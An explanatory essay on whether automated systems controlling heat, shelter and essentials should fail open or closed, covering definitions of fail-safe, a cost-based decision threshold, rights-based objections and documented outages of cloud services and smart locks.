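# Which way should automated systems fail when they control heat, shelter and essentials?

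## What does it mean for a system to fail open or fail closed?

Automated systems now control access to many of the things people need to live. An electronic lock lets residents into a block of flats, a controller switches the boiler on and off, a smart meter can disconnect the electricity remotely, and a program in a government office works out who receives a benefit. Some of these systems use machine learning, many follow fixed rules, and a few consist of little more than a magnet and a switch. Any of them can break, lose power or contact, or lack a piece of information. When that happens, the door is still either locked or open, and the payment either goes out or doesn't. A system fails open if it gives the person access in that situation, and fails closed if it denies access.

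Suppose the front door of a block of flats has an electric lock, and a reader on the wall checks each resident's key fob against a list. At two on a January morning, the power fails. Someone inside wants to leave, a resident wants to come home, and a burglar is trying door handles nearby. The reader can no longer distinguish the resident from the burglar, so the lock will either let both in or keep both out.

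A *gate* is any device, rule or program that decides whether a person gets a necessity. The lock on the front door is a gate that controls access to shelter. A gate *fails open* if the person gets or keeps access when it cannot decide. A front door that fails open lets the resident in, but a burglar can walk in too. A gate *fails closed* if it refuses the person or cuts the person off when it cannot decide, so a front door that fails closed keeps both of them out. Other gates *hold their last state*. For example, some locks need power to move the bolt in either direction, so in a power cut a locked door stays locked, and a door that the caretaker had unlocked for a delivery stays unlocked.

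Shutting out the resident is a *false denial*, which means refusing or cutting off someone entitled to access. Letting in the burglar is a *false grant*, which means giving access to someone not entitled to it. While the power is off, a door that fails open can produce only false grants, and a door that fails closed can produce only false denials. A door that holds its last state can produce either, depending on whether the caretaker left it locked. Whether an error happens also depends on who turns up, so an unlocked door does no harm on a night without burglars.

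A person inside can usually leave whichever way an electric door lock fails. iDigHardware's *Fail Safe vs Fail Secure* (2012), a guide for people who specify door hardware, explains that on most electric locks the inside handle works the latch mechanically, so the choice of failure mode normally affects only the outside of the door. iDigHardware's *FAQs About Fail Safe and Fail Secure* (2022) notes that building codes make the same distinction, requiring "free egress (not free access)" for certain locks in a power failure. The same door can therefore be open to someone leaving and closed to someone arriving, so anyone who calls it fail-open has to say for whom. The resident may also carry a metal key that turns the latch from outside without electricity. That key is an *override*, a way for a person to restore access without the automated system's authorization.

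### Two opposite meanings of "fail-safe"

The commonest word for good behaviour in a failure is "fail-safe", and it is a poor guide to what the front door should do.

In the door trade, "fail-safe" has a fixed meaning. iDigHardware defines a fail-safe lock as one that is "unlocked on the access side when power is removed", while a fail-secure lock is locked on that side. Safety engineers use "fail-safe" more broadly, for a system that moves to a harmless state. The US Department of Energy's *Fail-Safe* definition covers designs that "become safe, and remain safe" when a component fails or loses the energy that drives it. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), from the international electrical vocabulary, defines the term as "capable of preserving safety in the case of failure" and adds that the safe conditions should be defined for the particular application. For example, standing still is usually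 safe for a train but never for an aircraft in flight, and the safe state for a door depends on whether the designer is thinking of fire or theft.

Computer security uses "fail-safe" in the opposite sense. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) list eight design principles for shared computers. One is "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system denies access by default and allows it only under specified conditions. If the reader at the front door is dead, the system cannot confirm that anyone has permission, so the door stays locked. A locksmith asked to make the same door fail-safe would wire it to unlock.

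Saltzer and Schroeder prefer a default of no permission because a wrong refusal is "a safe situation, since it will be quickly detected". If a building's lock works from a list of people to admit and someone leaves a name off, the lock refuses that person, who complains, and the building manager corrects the list. If the lock works from a list of people to keep out, a missing name lets in someone it should have stopped, and nobody may ever find out. They add that the designers of any large system will think too little about some of the objects they are protecting, and that a default of no permission is safer for those objects.

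This argument works well for files on a shared computer but carries over badly to necessities. The resident on the pavement notices the mistake at once but is still cold, and a quick correction needs someone who hears the complaint and has the power to act on it. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about stored information, and they mention government social service systems as an example of computers whose records need protection. They also recognised that losing access can do harm. They count it among three kinds of security violation when an intruder causes it, and they observe that withdrawing a user's permission immediately, in the middle of use, "may severely disrupt the user". They offered the eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

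Later security writers kept the principle but narrowed it. Smith (2012), reviewing the 1975 list, restates it for access control as "deny by default". *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, treats failing open as a defect in itself and reserves "failing safe" for the restrictive state. It attributes the defect to designers who want a product to "fail functional" to save on administration and support. But a door that fails functional can be better for someone who would otherwise be locked outside.

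In *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, Shirey (2007) records both senses of "fail-safe", calls them "opposing design alternatives", and advises against using the word in internet documents without defining it. The table shows how each definition applies to the outside of the front door during the power cut.

| Source | Term | Result for people outside |
|---|---|---|
| iDigHardware | fail safe | The door unlocks |
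| iDigHardware | fail secure | The door stays locked |
| Electropedia | fail-safe | Depends on what the designer has defined as safe |
| Saltzer and Schroeder | fail-safe defaults | The door stays locked |
| Shirey, sense 1 | fail-safe | The door stays locked |
| Shirey, sense 2 | fail-safe | Whatever prevents damage to life and property, even if security suffers |
| MITRE | failing safe | The door stays locked |

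Two related terms are less ambiguous. A *fail-secure* system still meets its security requirements when something fails, even if the failure does damage elsewhere. A *fail-operational* system keeps working normally despite the fault, as a lock with a backup battery does. Computer scientists usually discuss this second property as fault tolerance. *Application-level Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (De Florio, 2016) describes it, in a phrase from the computer scientist Algirdas Avižienis, as "preserving the delivery of expected services" despite errors inside the system.

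The two senses of "fail-safe" do not always conflict. Smith illustrates the 1975 principle with a shop's emergency exit, which always keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave in an emergency. *In my Wish List, an Automated Tool for Fail-Secure Design Analysis* (Le Guernic, 2014) describes an office building where a power cut unlocks the office doors and locks the safes, so that the staff can escape while the secret documents stay protected. Both designs work because the people to let through and the people or things to hold back are on different sides of a door, or behind different doors. A home's front door lacks this separation, since a locked-out resident and a burglar are both outside it.

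The terms "open" and "closed" are useful because they describe what happens to the person without implying whether that is safe. They can be confusing when applied to electricity, because an electrician's open switch passes no current, whereas an electricity supply that fails open, in the sense defined above, stays on.

### Faults, doubt and silent failure

A gate's *default on a fault* is how it responds to losing power, network, software or a data source. Many of the hard cases instead involve its *default in doubt*, which is what it does when it is working but its information is missing, late or contradictory. For example, the power is on and the reader works, but a new tenant holds up a fob that the managing agent has not yet added to the list. *Fail-safe*, an entry in the legal publisher Irwin Law's glossary, applies the term to both a failure and "an inability of a system to deal with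 a problem". Its example is a self-driving car that stops at the side of the road because it cannot work out another safe response to the conditions there, which can happen even if nothing in the car has broken.

The same system can have different defaults for the two situations. The front door might unlock in a power cut but stay locked when it cannot match a fob. A benefits system might repeat last month's payment when the tax database goes offline, but stop the payment when a claimant's form does not arrive.

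A *silent failure* is a wrong decision that the system delivers as if it were normal. Suppose the managing agent mistypes a resident's fob number. The lock finds no match for the fob, shows its usual red light and stays shut. Because the lock detects no fault or missing information, neither default applies, and making it fail open would not have helped the resident.

A large internet outage on 18 November 2025 produced most of these behaviours. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries and screens traffic for other organisations' websites, reported that a change to database permissions had doubled the size of a file used by a machine-learning model. The model scores each visit for signs that it comes from a bot. The file normally contained about 60 of the traits that the model uses, and the software had room for 200, but the faulty file contained more than that. Cloudflare was running two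 versions of the program that passes visits on to websites. In the newer version, the oversized file caused an error that the code did not handle, and visitors got an error page. That version failed closed, and it did so visibly. An automated test detected the trouble three minutes after the first errors reached customers' traffic. The older version showed no error. It gave every visit a bot score of zero, so websites with rules for blocking bots would have turned away large numbers of human visitors as if the rules were working normally.

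The older version, which gave false scores, did less damage than the version that failed visibly, so at 13:05 engineers moved two of the company's own services back to it. A false score did harm only where a rule acted on it, and customers who did not use the scores noticed nothing. Elsewhere in the network, a service that checks logins for companies' internal applications turned most users away but left alone anyone who had already logged in, so it failed closed for new logins and held its last state for existing ones. An email filter lost one of its sources on senders' reputations but kept delivering mail with less accurate spam detection, so it leaned towards failing open.

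### Who chooses the default, and whom it protects

Nothing in Cloudflare's account suggests that anyone had decided an oversized file should take websites offline under one version of a program and corrupt scores under the other. Every gate has a default response to failure, and if no designer chooses it, the materials or the code determine it. Magnetic locks come only in a version that unlocks when the power fails, because a magnet without current releases the door. A program may read an empty box on a benefits form as zero, in which case the claimant gets too much if the box is for income and may get nothing if it is for hours of care needed.

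Careful design reduces the number of these accidental defaults but doesn't eliminate them. De Florio points out that a fault-tolerant program copes only with the faults its designers listed, and is as defenceless as any ordinary program against all others. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in *Principles of Computer System Design*, warn that most users never change a default, so the one that comes with the product should be safe.

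After the outage, Cloudflare's engineers reviewed their products and decided how they should fail. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange Fail Small Complete*, critical systems now fall back on the last configuration known to be good, which the company calls "fail stale". Where that is impossible, they follow a reviewed decision to fail open or closed. Failing stale resembles holding the last state, but a lock that holds its last state simply stays locked or unlocked, while a lock that fails stale keeps checking fobs against yesterday's list, so it admits yesterday's residents but refuses a tenant who moved in this morning.

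A designer who chooses a default deliberately must still decide whose safety counts. When a benefits system stops paying because a document is missing, it protects public money from a possible wrongful payment, but the claimant's rent goes unpaid. Le Guernic distinguishes safety, which protects a system's surroundings from the system, from security, which protects what the system holds from its surroundings. In these terms, the treasury wants security and the claimant wants safety, and both could call the default they want fail-safe. "Open" and "closed", as defined above, always describe the position of the person who needs what the system provides, so a system that stops paying fails closed even if stopping seems prudent to the treasury.

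Some designs fall between failing open and failing closed. A *grace period* continues access for a fixed time after a fault or an adverse finding. For example, a benefits office might keep paying for four more weeks while it looks for a missing document. A *floor* is a guaranteed minimum supply or payment that neither a fault nor an automated decision can remove. Shirey's glossary includes a related computing term, "fail-soft", for a system that responds to a failure by shutting down only its non-essential functions. A fail-soft electricity supply might cut off a household's car charger but keep the lights and the boiler on.

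## How can the right direction of failure be worked out?

Both defaults produce errors, so the choice depends on how often each error would happen and how much harm it would do. Let *p* be the chance that the person at the gate is entitled to access, *D* the harm of a false denial, and *G* the harm of a false grant. Both harms cover the whole time the failure lasts.

### The break-even point

A gate that fails open does harm only if the person is not entitled, which has a chance of 1 − *p*. Its expected harm, meaning the harm multiplied by its chance, is therefore (1 − *p*) × *G*. A gate that fails closed does harm only if the person is entitled, so its expected harm is *p* × *D*. Failing open costs less when

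(1 − *p*) × *G* < *p* × *D*

Adding *p* × *G* to both sides gives *G* < *p* × (*D* + *G*), and dividing by *D* + *G* gives the rule:

*p* > *G* / (*D* + *G*)

The same threshold appears in several fields. Elkan (2001) states it for programs that sort cases into two classes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) apply it to doctors deciding whether to treat in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*. Doctors already reason roughly this way. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

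Suppose, for illustration, that wrongly cutting off a home's heat for a night does 100 units of harm and wrongly supplying it does 5. The system should then fail open if the probability that the person is entitled to heat is above 5/105, or about 0.048. If one person in twenty is entitled, failing open has an expected harm of 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 and failing closed has an expected harm of 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the heat should stay on.

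The rule can also favour failing closed. If leaking a file does 99 times as much harm as wrongly refusing a computer user, Saltzer and Schroeder's default of no permission is right unless the probability that the user is authorised exceeds the threshold of 0.99.

Only the ratio of the two harms matters, because multiplying both by ten leaves the threshold unchanged. Nixon and colleagues use this to avoid assigning values to things that are hard to value. They start from *p* and calculate the ratio of harms at which the two choices break even, (1 − *p*)/*p*. If one person in twenty is entitled, the ratio is 19, so the designer only has to judge whether a night without heat is more than nineteen times as bad as a night of heat supplied in error. A rough range is often enough. If *D* is between 2 and 50 times *G*, the threshold lies between 0.33 and 0.02, and a gate should fail open anywhere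 in that range if 98% of its users are entitled.

Elkan points out that all losses must be measured from the same baseline, and that a wrong decision must count as a greater loss than a right one, or the policy with the smallest loss may be to treat everybody alike. A benefits office that looks only at its own budget gets this wrong. It records a wrongful payment of £400 as a loss of £400 and a wrongful refusal as no loss at all. This sets *D* to zero and the threshold to 1, so by this calculation the office should refuse everyone whose entitlement is less than certain. *D* has to include the harm to the person refused, which never appears in the office's accounts.

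### Outages, flags and attacks

In an outage the gate has no information about individuals, so *p* is the share of its users who are entitled. For a home's heat or electricity, nearly all users usually are. If 98 users in 100 are entitled, failing closed does less harm overall only if a false grant is more than 49 times as harmful as a false denial.

An adverse flag on a person lowers *p*, though often by less than people expect. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 9,800 of 10,000 benefit claimants are entitled, and a fraud check flags 5% of the entitled claimants and 60% of the other 200. The check flags 490 people who are entitled and 120 who are not, so about 80% of the flagged claimants should still receive the money.

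Nixon and colleagues give a quick way to do this calculation, which is to multiply the odds before the evidence by a likelihood ratio. The ratio is how common the evidence is in one group divided by how common it is in the other. Here the odds of entitlement start at 49 to 1. The flag is 12 times as common among claimants who are not entitled as among those who are, so the likelihood ratio is 1/12 and the odds fall to about 4 to 1. With *D* at 100 and *G* at 5, the break-even odds are 1 to 20. The flag would have to be more than 980 times as common among claimants who are not entitled for stopping the payment to be the better choice.

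All of this depends on a reliable *p*, which a computer's score may not provide. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds don't guarantee error rates when a model's probabilities are overconfident or badly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often the predicted event happens. Elkan adds that a probability that is correct for one population is wrong for another with a different share of entitled people, and gives a formula for adjusting it. A fraud score developed on suspicious cases would therefore overstate the chance that ordinary claimants are committing fraud.

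A fault can also be evidence about the person at the door, if that person could have caused it. Suppose that 99 of every 100 people who try a front door are residents, and that a lockout does 100 units of harm and a break-in 50. The door should then unlock if *p*, the probability that the person is a resident, is above a third. A power cut across the whole district is equally likely whether a resident or a burglar is at the door, so *p* stays at 0.99 and the door should unlock. Now suppose that the lock's power supply sits in an unlocked cabinet outside. The power is off one time in 1,000 when a resident arrives, but half the time when a burglar does, because the burglar has switched it off. The fault is 500 times as common with a burglar at the door, so the odds of a resident fall from 99 to 1 to about 1 to 5. That lowers *p* to roughly 0.17, which is below the threshold, so the door should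 stay locked.

The designer could instead move the power supply indoors, which restores the case for unlocking. A lock that can distinguish a local fault from a district-wide one would also help. Some attackers want to cut people off rather than get in. Someone who remotely disables 10,000 boilers wants households to be wrongly denied heat, and such an attack gives no reason to doubt that those households are entitled to it. If the boilers fail closed, the attacker only has to cause a fault to cut off the heat.

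### Why the clock and the thermometer matter

The harm of a false denial rarely grows over time at the same rate as the harm of a false grant. An hour without heat is a nuisance for most people, while a freezing night without it can kill. The invented figures below are for a home whose heating supply has been flagged as possibly unauthorised. The cost of wrongly supplying heat grows steadily, while the harm of wrongly cutting it off grows faster and faster.

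| Length of failure | *D* | *G* | Threshold for failing open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 hours | 40 | 8 | 0.17 |
| 24 hours | 1,000 | 24 | 0.02 |

If *p* is 0.3, failing closed is better for a failure of one hour, but failing open is much better for one of eight hours or more. Neither default is right for every length of failure. A gate could stay closed at first and open by itself after a set time, or when the indoor temperature falls to a set level.

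A gate that cannot switch later has to use the averages of *D* and *G*, and a designer who considers only the typical fault will get them wrong. Suppose nine faults in ten last an hour and the tenth lasts a day. The average *D* is then about 101 and the average *G* is 3.3, which gives a threshold of 0.03. The typical fault alone would give 0.50, because nearly all the expected harm comes from the rare long failure.

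Evidence from real outages broadly supports this pattern. Insurance Journal (2022) reported the Texas health department's final count of 246 deaths from the winter storm and grid collapse of February 2021. Of these, 161 were from hypothermia, and 125 of those people were aged 60 or older. Another 25 people died when an existing illness got worse, for example because dialysis or oxygen treatment was interrupted. The count covers the whole storm, so it doesn't isolate the effect of losing power at home. It may also be too low. The Texas Tribune (2022) reported that experts thought a full count may never be possible.

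Short outages can also do harm. McBrien, Mork and colleagues (2026), in *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations*, compared outages in 2,161 US counties with hospital admissions among some 23 million people aged 65 and over. Each extra hour without power went with a rise of about 0.1% in the next day's emergency admissions for heart and circulatory disease. A straight line fitted the data best, and the researchers found no length of outage below which the effect vanished. They counted an hour as an outage if at least 1% of a county's customers had no power. Most people in an affected county may therefore have had electricity, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. An hour's outage can put a few people in hospital even when it is trivial for nearly every household.

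The straight line describes an average over many homes and all kinds of weather. In deep cold, a single house becomes dangerous when it runs out of stored heat, and the time this takes varies greatly between houses. *Surviving the Next Polar Vortex*, from the American energy non-profit RMI, modelled five houses without power in Duluth, Minnesota. The 1950s house fell below 40°F (about 4°C) after 8 hours, the 1980s house after 23, and a house built to the 2009 code after 45. A house designed to need almost no purchased energy lasted 61 hours, and one built to the Passive House standard, which requires very good insulation, lasted 152. Outdoor temperatures were between 5 and −25°F (−15 and −32°C) over seven days (Gartman, 2022).

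A timer set for the average house would open far too late for the oldest one. An indoor thermometer is a better trigger, with a short timer as a backup in case the thermometer has failed. The season matters too. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, a study of the Tokyo area, found that outages there had little effect on deaths. It lists timing, cause and temperature among the factors that determine the harm.

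The right direction of failure depends on the people inside as much as on the building. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) sets a separate threshold for each case because the harm from an error varies between cases, and a gate could do the same for each home. McBrien and colleagues note that many batteries for medical equipment last eight hours, so *D* may rise sharply at that point for someone who depends on an oxygen machine. The gate would need a local record of that dependence, because an outage may also cut it off from the supplier's records.

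Sometimes a system should continue access at first and end it later, as a grace period does. This is the right order when the harm of wrongly granting access grows faster than the harm of wrongly denying it. For example, an unlocked front door attracts few burglars in ten minutes but may attract several in a week.

### Harms that can be repaid, and outages that hit everyone

*D* and *G* should count only the harm that remains after any remedy. If a benefits office stops a £400 payment by mistake and sends the money two weeks later, the back pay doesn't undo missed meals, interest on a loan or an eviction. An overpayment costs less than it first appears if the office can recover most of it, but taking money back from a poor household does harm of its own, which belongs in *G*. The difference is greater with heat and electricity, because a supplier can bill for energy it supplied in error,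 but nobody can compensate a person who has died of cold.

In a large outage, the remedy may also not arrive in time. Suppose a building company's help line can let in 20 locked-out residents an hour. If one lock fails, the resident waits a few minutes, but if a software fault locks out 2,000 residents at once, the last of them waits 100 hours. The fault in each lock is the same, but *D* is far larger, so a default that is acceptable for one broken lock may be dangerous for a whole network of locks.

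In line with this, McBrien and colleagues found that emergency admissions for respiratory disease were 2.5% higher on days when at least 1% of a county's customers lost power for eight hours or more, and 6.7% higher when at least 5% did. The researchers suggest that fewer neighbours have heat or electricity to share in a large outage. Part of the difference may also come from measurement, because a larger share of the people counted as exposed had actually lost power.

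In some emergencies the gate cannot fail open for everybody, because supplies are too short. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) distinguishes independent decisions, where the consequences of one do not depend on how many others there are, from decisions that ration a fixed number of places. The break-even rule is for independent decisions. If a grid can supply only half the homes in a city, leaving every home connected could bring down the whole grid, so the problem becomes which homes get priority.

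### Should anyone put a price on subsistence?

Someone can accept all of this arithmetic and still think it is the wrong way to decide whether a person has heat. The philosopher Henry Shue argues that people have a right to subsistence, which he defines as including adequate food, clothing and shelter (quoted in Nickel, *Poverty and rights*). As Tomalty explains in *The Link between Subsistence and Human Rights*, Shue holds that people enjoy a right only if society reasonably guarantees it against "standard threats", which are common, serious and remediable. People who lack subsistence can be pressed into trading away their other rights to get it, so Shue concludes that anyone who believes in human rights must also accept a right to subsistence.

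Power cuts, dropped connections and lost forms are common and serious, and they can be remedied. So on Shue's view, a household whose heat stops whenever a distant server fails is not enjoying its right, even in a winter when the server keeps working. The break-even rule also lets many small savings for other people outweigh one person's loss of a necessity, and preventing such trades is a large part of what rights are for.

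Tomalty doubts that Shue's argument establishes a universal moral right, because a right requires somebody who owes the duty, and no particular person owes help to everyone in poverty. This objection doesn't apply to a legal right, which people hold against their own state. It also has less force in the case of a gate, since an identifiable landlord, supplier or public office controls it. And a gate that shuts off heat takes something away from a household. Many people who doubt that there is a general duty to provide heat would still call that wrong.

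Risk is a harder problem for the rights view. An absolute ban on endangering anyone's subsistence or security would rule out both a front door that fails locked, which may leave a resident in the cold, and one that fails unlocked, which may let in an attacker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls such bans unworkable for governments and other institutions, and describes problems with the obvious alternative, a maximum permitted risk. Any particular maximum looks arbitrary, and small risks add up. Suppose a rule allows no household more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly losing its heat, and a supplier with 10,000 homes keeps each at 1 in 2,000. Every home is within the limit, but on average five will wrongly lose their heat.

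Another approach described in the encyclopedia gives violating the right a very large weight and caps the weight of everything less important. Suppose that violating the right counts for 1,000 and nothing on the other side can count for more than 100. The break-even rule then gives a threshold of about 0.09, so the gate may fail closed only if the person is very probably not entitled. A stricter view of the right means a larger *D* and a lower threshold. This brings the rights view and the cost view much closer together than they first appear. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to put a sum of money on a life.

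Some of the objection still holds, because the break-even rule weighs the chance of harm without considering whether it is fair for this particular person to bear it. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, the philosopher Smith (2024) writes that many philosophers accept a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm, but find it hard to say exactly what that right involves. The encyclopedia quotes a test from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, that a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. A tenant whose lock occasionally fails closed might accept that risk, because the same lock keeps burglars out. The advantage is much harder to see for a claimant who goes without rent money so that the treasury avoids a few wrongful payments.

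### Do lenient defaults invite abuse?

The opposite objection is that a lenient default changes how people behave. If a meter keeps the power on whenever it loses contact, a customer can unplug its aerial and stop paying. A claimant whose benefit continues until a document arrives has a reason to send it late. Other customers and taxpayers pay for this without having agreed to it, including some who are barely getting by. The operator also has less reason to make repairs, because people don't call to complain about a gate that fails open, so it may stay broken for months.

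The objection is right that *p* is not fixed. *The threshold model revisited* allows for cases in medicine where the probabilities and the values of the outcomes depend on each other, and the same can happen at a gate once people learn its default. But this changes the answer only if enough people abuse the default. With *D* at 100 and *G* at 5, cutting off 100 entitled households does 10,000 units of harm, so failing open does less harm until more than 2,000 households abuse it. If *D* were only twice *G*, that number would fall to 200. The abuse objection is therefore weak for heat in January but could be decisive for something people can do without for a while.

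Shue's *Global environment and international inequality* addresses a similar worry, that asking the rich to contribute at a higher rate will discourage effort. Shue replies that people can have some incentive without having unlimited incentive, and that how much is enough is a factual question for each case. A supplier likewise needs some way to discourage tampering with gates, but a later bill, an inspection or a fine may be enough, without cutting off anyone's heat. A simple remedy for the operator's own neglect is for the gate to sound an alarm when it fails open.

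Other people do bear a burden. Reason's *Wrong about Rights*, a hostile review of Shue's book on basic rights, notes Shue's answer that rights to security also put burdens on others. That answer shows that a burden on others does not rule out a right, though it leaves open how large the burden may be. The burden is easiest to defend when it has a limit, as with a grace period that ends on a fixed date or a guarantee that covers only a minimum.

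### How a floor can satisfy both views

A floor, or guaranteed minimum, often does better than failing fully open or fully closed, because the first few degrees of warmth prevent most of the danger, while the cost of supplying heat in error grows roughly with the amount supplied. With the earlier figures of 100 for a full false denial and 5 for a full false grant, if a floor does 5 units of harm to an entitled household, which is chilly but safe, and 1 unit when the household is not entitled, its expected harm is 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. That is lower than the harm of failing closed when *p* is above about 0.01, and of failing open when *p* is below about 0.44. The floor does the least expected harm between those two points, where flagged cases often fall. In an ordinary outage, nearly everybody is entitled, so full supply is still better.

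A medical example in the encyclopedia has the same structure. A doctor can prescribe a drug that is very likely to relieve a patient's skin complaint without curing it, or choose between two others, one of which will cure the patient and one of which will kill. The doctor cannot tell which is which, so the first drug is the right choice, even though one of the others would certainly be better. A floor also avoids the disaster, although it is certain to be slightly wrong, because it gives either too little to an entitled household or something to a household that should get nothing.

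Shue argues that it is unfair not to guarantee everyone an adequate minimum when some people lack enough for a decent life, others have far more than enough, and there is easily enough for everyone. This still allows considerable inequality above the minimum, including whatever is needed as an incentive. A supplier could therefore protect a basic level of heat unconditionally and make everything beyond it depend on payment or proof of entitlement.

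The two views can still disagree about how high the floor should be. Someone counting costs will stop raising it when another degree of warmth costs more than the harm it prevents, while Shue's minimum has to allow a decent life, which is more than bare survival. Some necessities also can't be provided in part. A benefits office can pay half of a claim, but a front door is either locked or unlocked, so a floor for shelter would have to be something else, such as a heated lobby that never locks.

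## Which way should a home's electronic lock fail?

A front door is either locked or unlocked, but there can be more than one way to open it. Whether a failed lock strands someone depends on what the lock does without power and whether the person has another way to open the door, such as a metal key, a keypad code, a phone within radio range or a handle on the inside.

### What locks do without power

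A magnetic lock is an electromagnet on the door frame that grips a steel plate on the door, so it always fails open in a power cut. Getting out is harder while the power is on, because the inside handle has no latch to pull back. Drake (2018) explains in *ShortCodes Module 5* that these doors need extra release devices that cut the current when someone wants to leave. If the release device breaks while the power is on, the lock fails closed and the people inside can't open the door.

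An electric strike replaces the fixed metal plate in the door frame that an ordinary latch catches on. When the strike releases, someone outside can push the door open without turning the handle. Greene points out in *Decoded* that the ordinary lock stays on the door and works as before, so people can leave at any time. Manufacturers can build a strike that needs power to stay locked or one that needs power to unlock.

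Fire safety can also be a reason to keep a door latched. Drake notes that a fire door must be closed and latched during a fire, because the latch stops the fire's pressure from pushing it open. A strike that released the latch in a power cut would remove this protection.

Many smart locks for houses are battery-powered deadbolts, in which a motor slides the bolt. When the batteries go flat, the bolt stays where it is. Most people lock the door when they go out, so for a resident coming home this usually amounts to failing closed.

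### How an unlock request reaches the bolt

Suppose a parent at work wants to let in a child who is home from school. The parent taps a button in the lock's app, and the phone sends a request over the mobile network to the lock maker's server. The server checks that the account is allowed to open the door, then sends the request through the home's broadband to a bridge, a small plug-in box that relays messages to the lock by short-range radio. A chip in the lock checks the message and starts the motor, which draws back the bolt.

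If any link in remote unlocking is broken, the bolt stays where it was. Suppose the phone, the mobile network, the server, the broadband, the bridge and the lock each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. All six then work together about 99.4% of the time, so remote unlocking is unavailable for about 52 hours a year. Other routes have fewer links. A phone beside the door can connect directly to many models of lock over Bluetooth, a keypad may need only the lock and its batteries, and a metal key needs no electronics.

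The table shows which routes usually survive each loss, for a battery deadbolt that has all of them.

| What fails | App over the internet | Phone over Bluetooth | Keypad | Metal key | Inside thumb turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server, broadband or bridge | No | Usually | Yes, if the lock stores the code | Yes | Yes |
| Resident's phone | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lock's batteries | No | No | Only with outside power | Yes | Yes |
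| Lock's software, during an update | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Motor, or its grip on the bolt | No | No | No | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |

Few real locks offer every route for opening them. Google's *Troubleshoot Nest × Yale Lock locking or unlocking problems* lists three ways to operate the lock: an app, a keypad and a thumb turn on the inside. When the batteries die, the app and keypad stop working, and a person outside has to hold a 9-volt battery against the lock to power it long enough to get in. A software update also disables the app and keypad for a few minutes.

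During an outage, a lock can still open for some people but not others. According to Google's *Troubleshoot your disconnected or offline Nest × Yale Lock*, most codes still work when the lock is offline, but anyone with scheduled access cannot use theirs. The keypad therefore keeps working for the family but fails closed for visitors whose access the owner has limited to certain times. A cleaner who is locked out can come back the next day, but a carer with a morning slot may be the only person due to see the resident that day.

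### When the server or the connection failed

On 10 October 2018, Yale's customers in Britain lost access to the app that controls its smart alarms, after what the company called unplanned network maintenance. Privacy International's *Network maintenance breaks Yale "smart lock" app* puts the outage at 24 hours and records complaints from customers who could not open or lock their doors. Yale denied that anyone was locked out. A spokesman told Tech Monitor (2018) that the locks worked independently of the alarm app, through a separate app or key tags, cards and PIN codes.

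A customer called Paul Morgan told the same outlet that he could not use the app to get into his house. Two of the four people who lived there had key fobs, which still worked, but both were out of town. Morgan thought the app was down for more than two days.

Both accounts can be true. The household had backups but had stopped relying on them because the app was more convenient than what Morgan called a "cheap bulky plastic fob". He planned to buy three more, one for a neighbour.

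The lock maker Tedee lost its remote service on 21 April 2026. The outage lasted 10 hours and 36 minutes, according to the outage tracker Pingoru's *Lock/unlock operations fail over the bridge* (2026). Tedee told customers that the locks would work as usual at the door and that the app had switched to a Bluetooth-only mode, according to company notices reproduced in IsDown's *Lock/unlock operations fail over the bridge* (2026). A resident with a phone could still get in, but a parent at work could not have opened the door for a child.

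Similar outages have happened at other times. Tedee's *Lock/Unlock operations fail over the bridge* (2024) gives the same instructions for an outage in April 2024, and Pingoru's *Lock/unlock operations fail over the bridge* (2025) records another in February 2025 that lasted 1 day and 22 hours. Tedee also advised customers not to log out of the app, presumably because logging back in needs the servers, and warned that the app might show the wrong lock status. If the app shows an open door as locked, the failure is silent, because the owner has no reason to go home and check.

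A keypad can depend on the server too. On 30 May 2025 an outage hit Schlage, an American lock brand owned by Allegion. *Schlage Outage* (2025), a notice from Hospitable, which makes software for rental hosts, reported that errors rose at about 9 a.m. Pacific time and that Schlage fixed the fault at about 5:30 p.m. Hospitable warned of failures in remote unlocking, PIN codes and the delivery of new codes to the locks. It added that Allegion's status page did not show the outage.

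The report of failing PIN codes is surprising, because Allegion's *Lock Not Responding in Schlage Home App, But Keypad Still Works* describes keypads that work without a connection to the Schlage cloud. The most likely explanation is that codes already stored in the lock kept working, but codes created that day never reached it. A family would hardly notice, but a guest arriving that afternoon with a new code would be locked out. Allegion's last resort for a lost connection is a factory reset, which erases every user code, so an owner who tries it during a server outage may lose the use of the keypad as well.

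The largest test of cloud-dependent homes so far came on 20 October 2025, when a failure at Amazon Web Services disrupted much of the internet. OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025) reports that the outage affected Ring doorbell cameras and Alexa speakers. TechRadar's *The 9 weirdest things that happened during Amazon's huge AWS outage* lists smart beds stuck in an inclined position but does not mention locks.

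Keycafe's boxes for exchanging keys had connection problems for more than 11 hours, according to Pingoru's *SmartBox Connectivity Issue* (2025). Brivo, which runs access systems for buildings, had slow service for more than 23 hours, according to Pingoru's *Identified Issue with Brivo Access* (2025). Neither company's notices mention a door that would not open, and there seems to be no documented case of the outage locking a household out. This is mildly reassuring about locks that can also be opened locally, but news reports don't cover people who find the app dead and use a key instead.

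### When the lock itself failed

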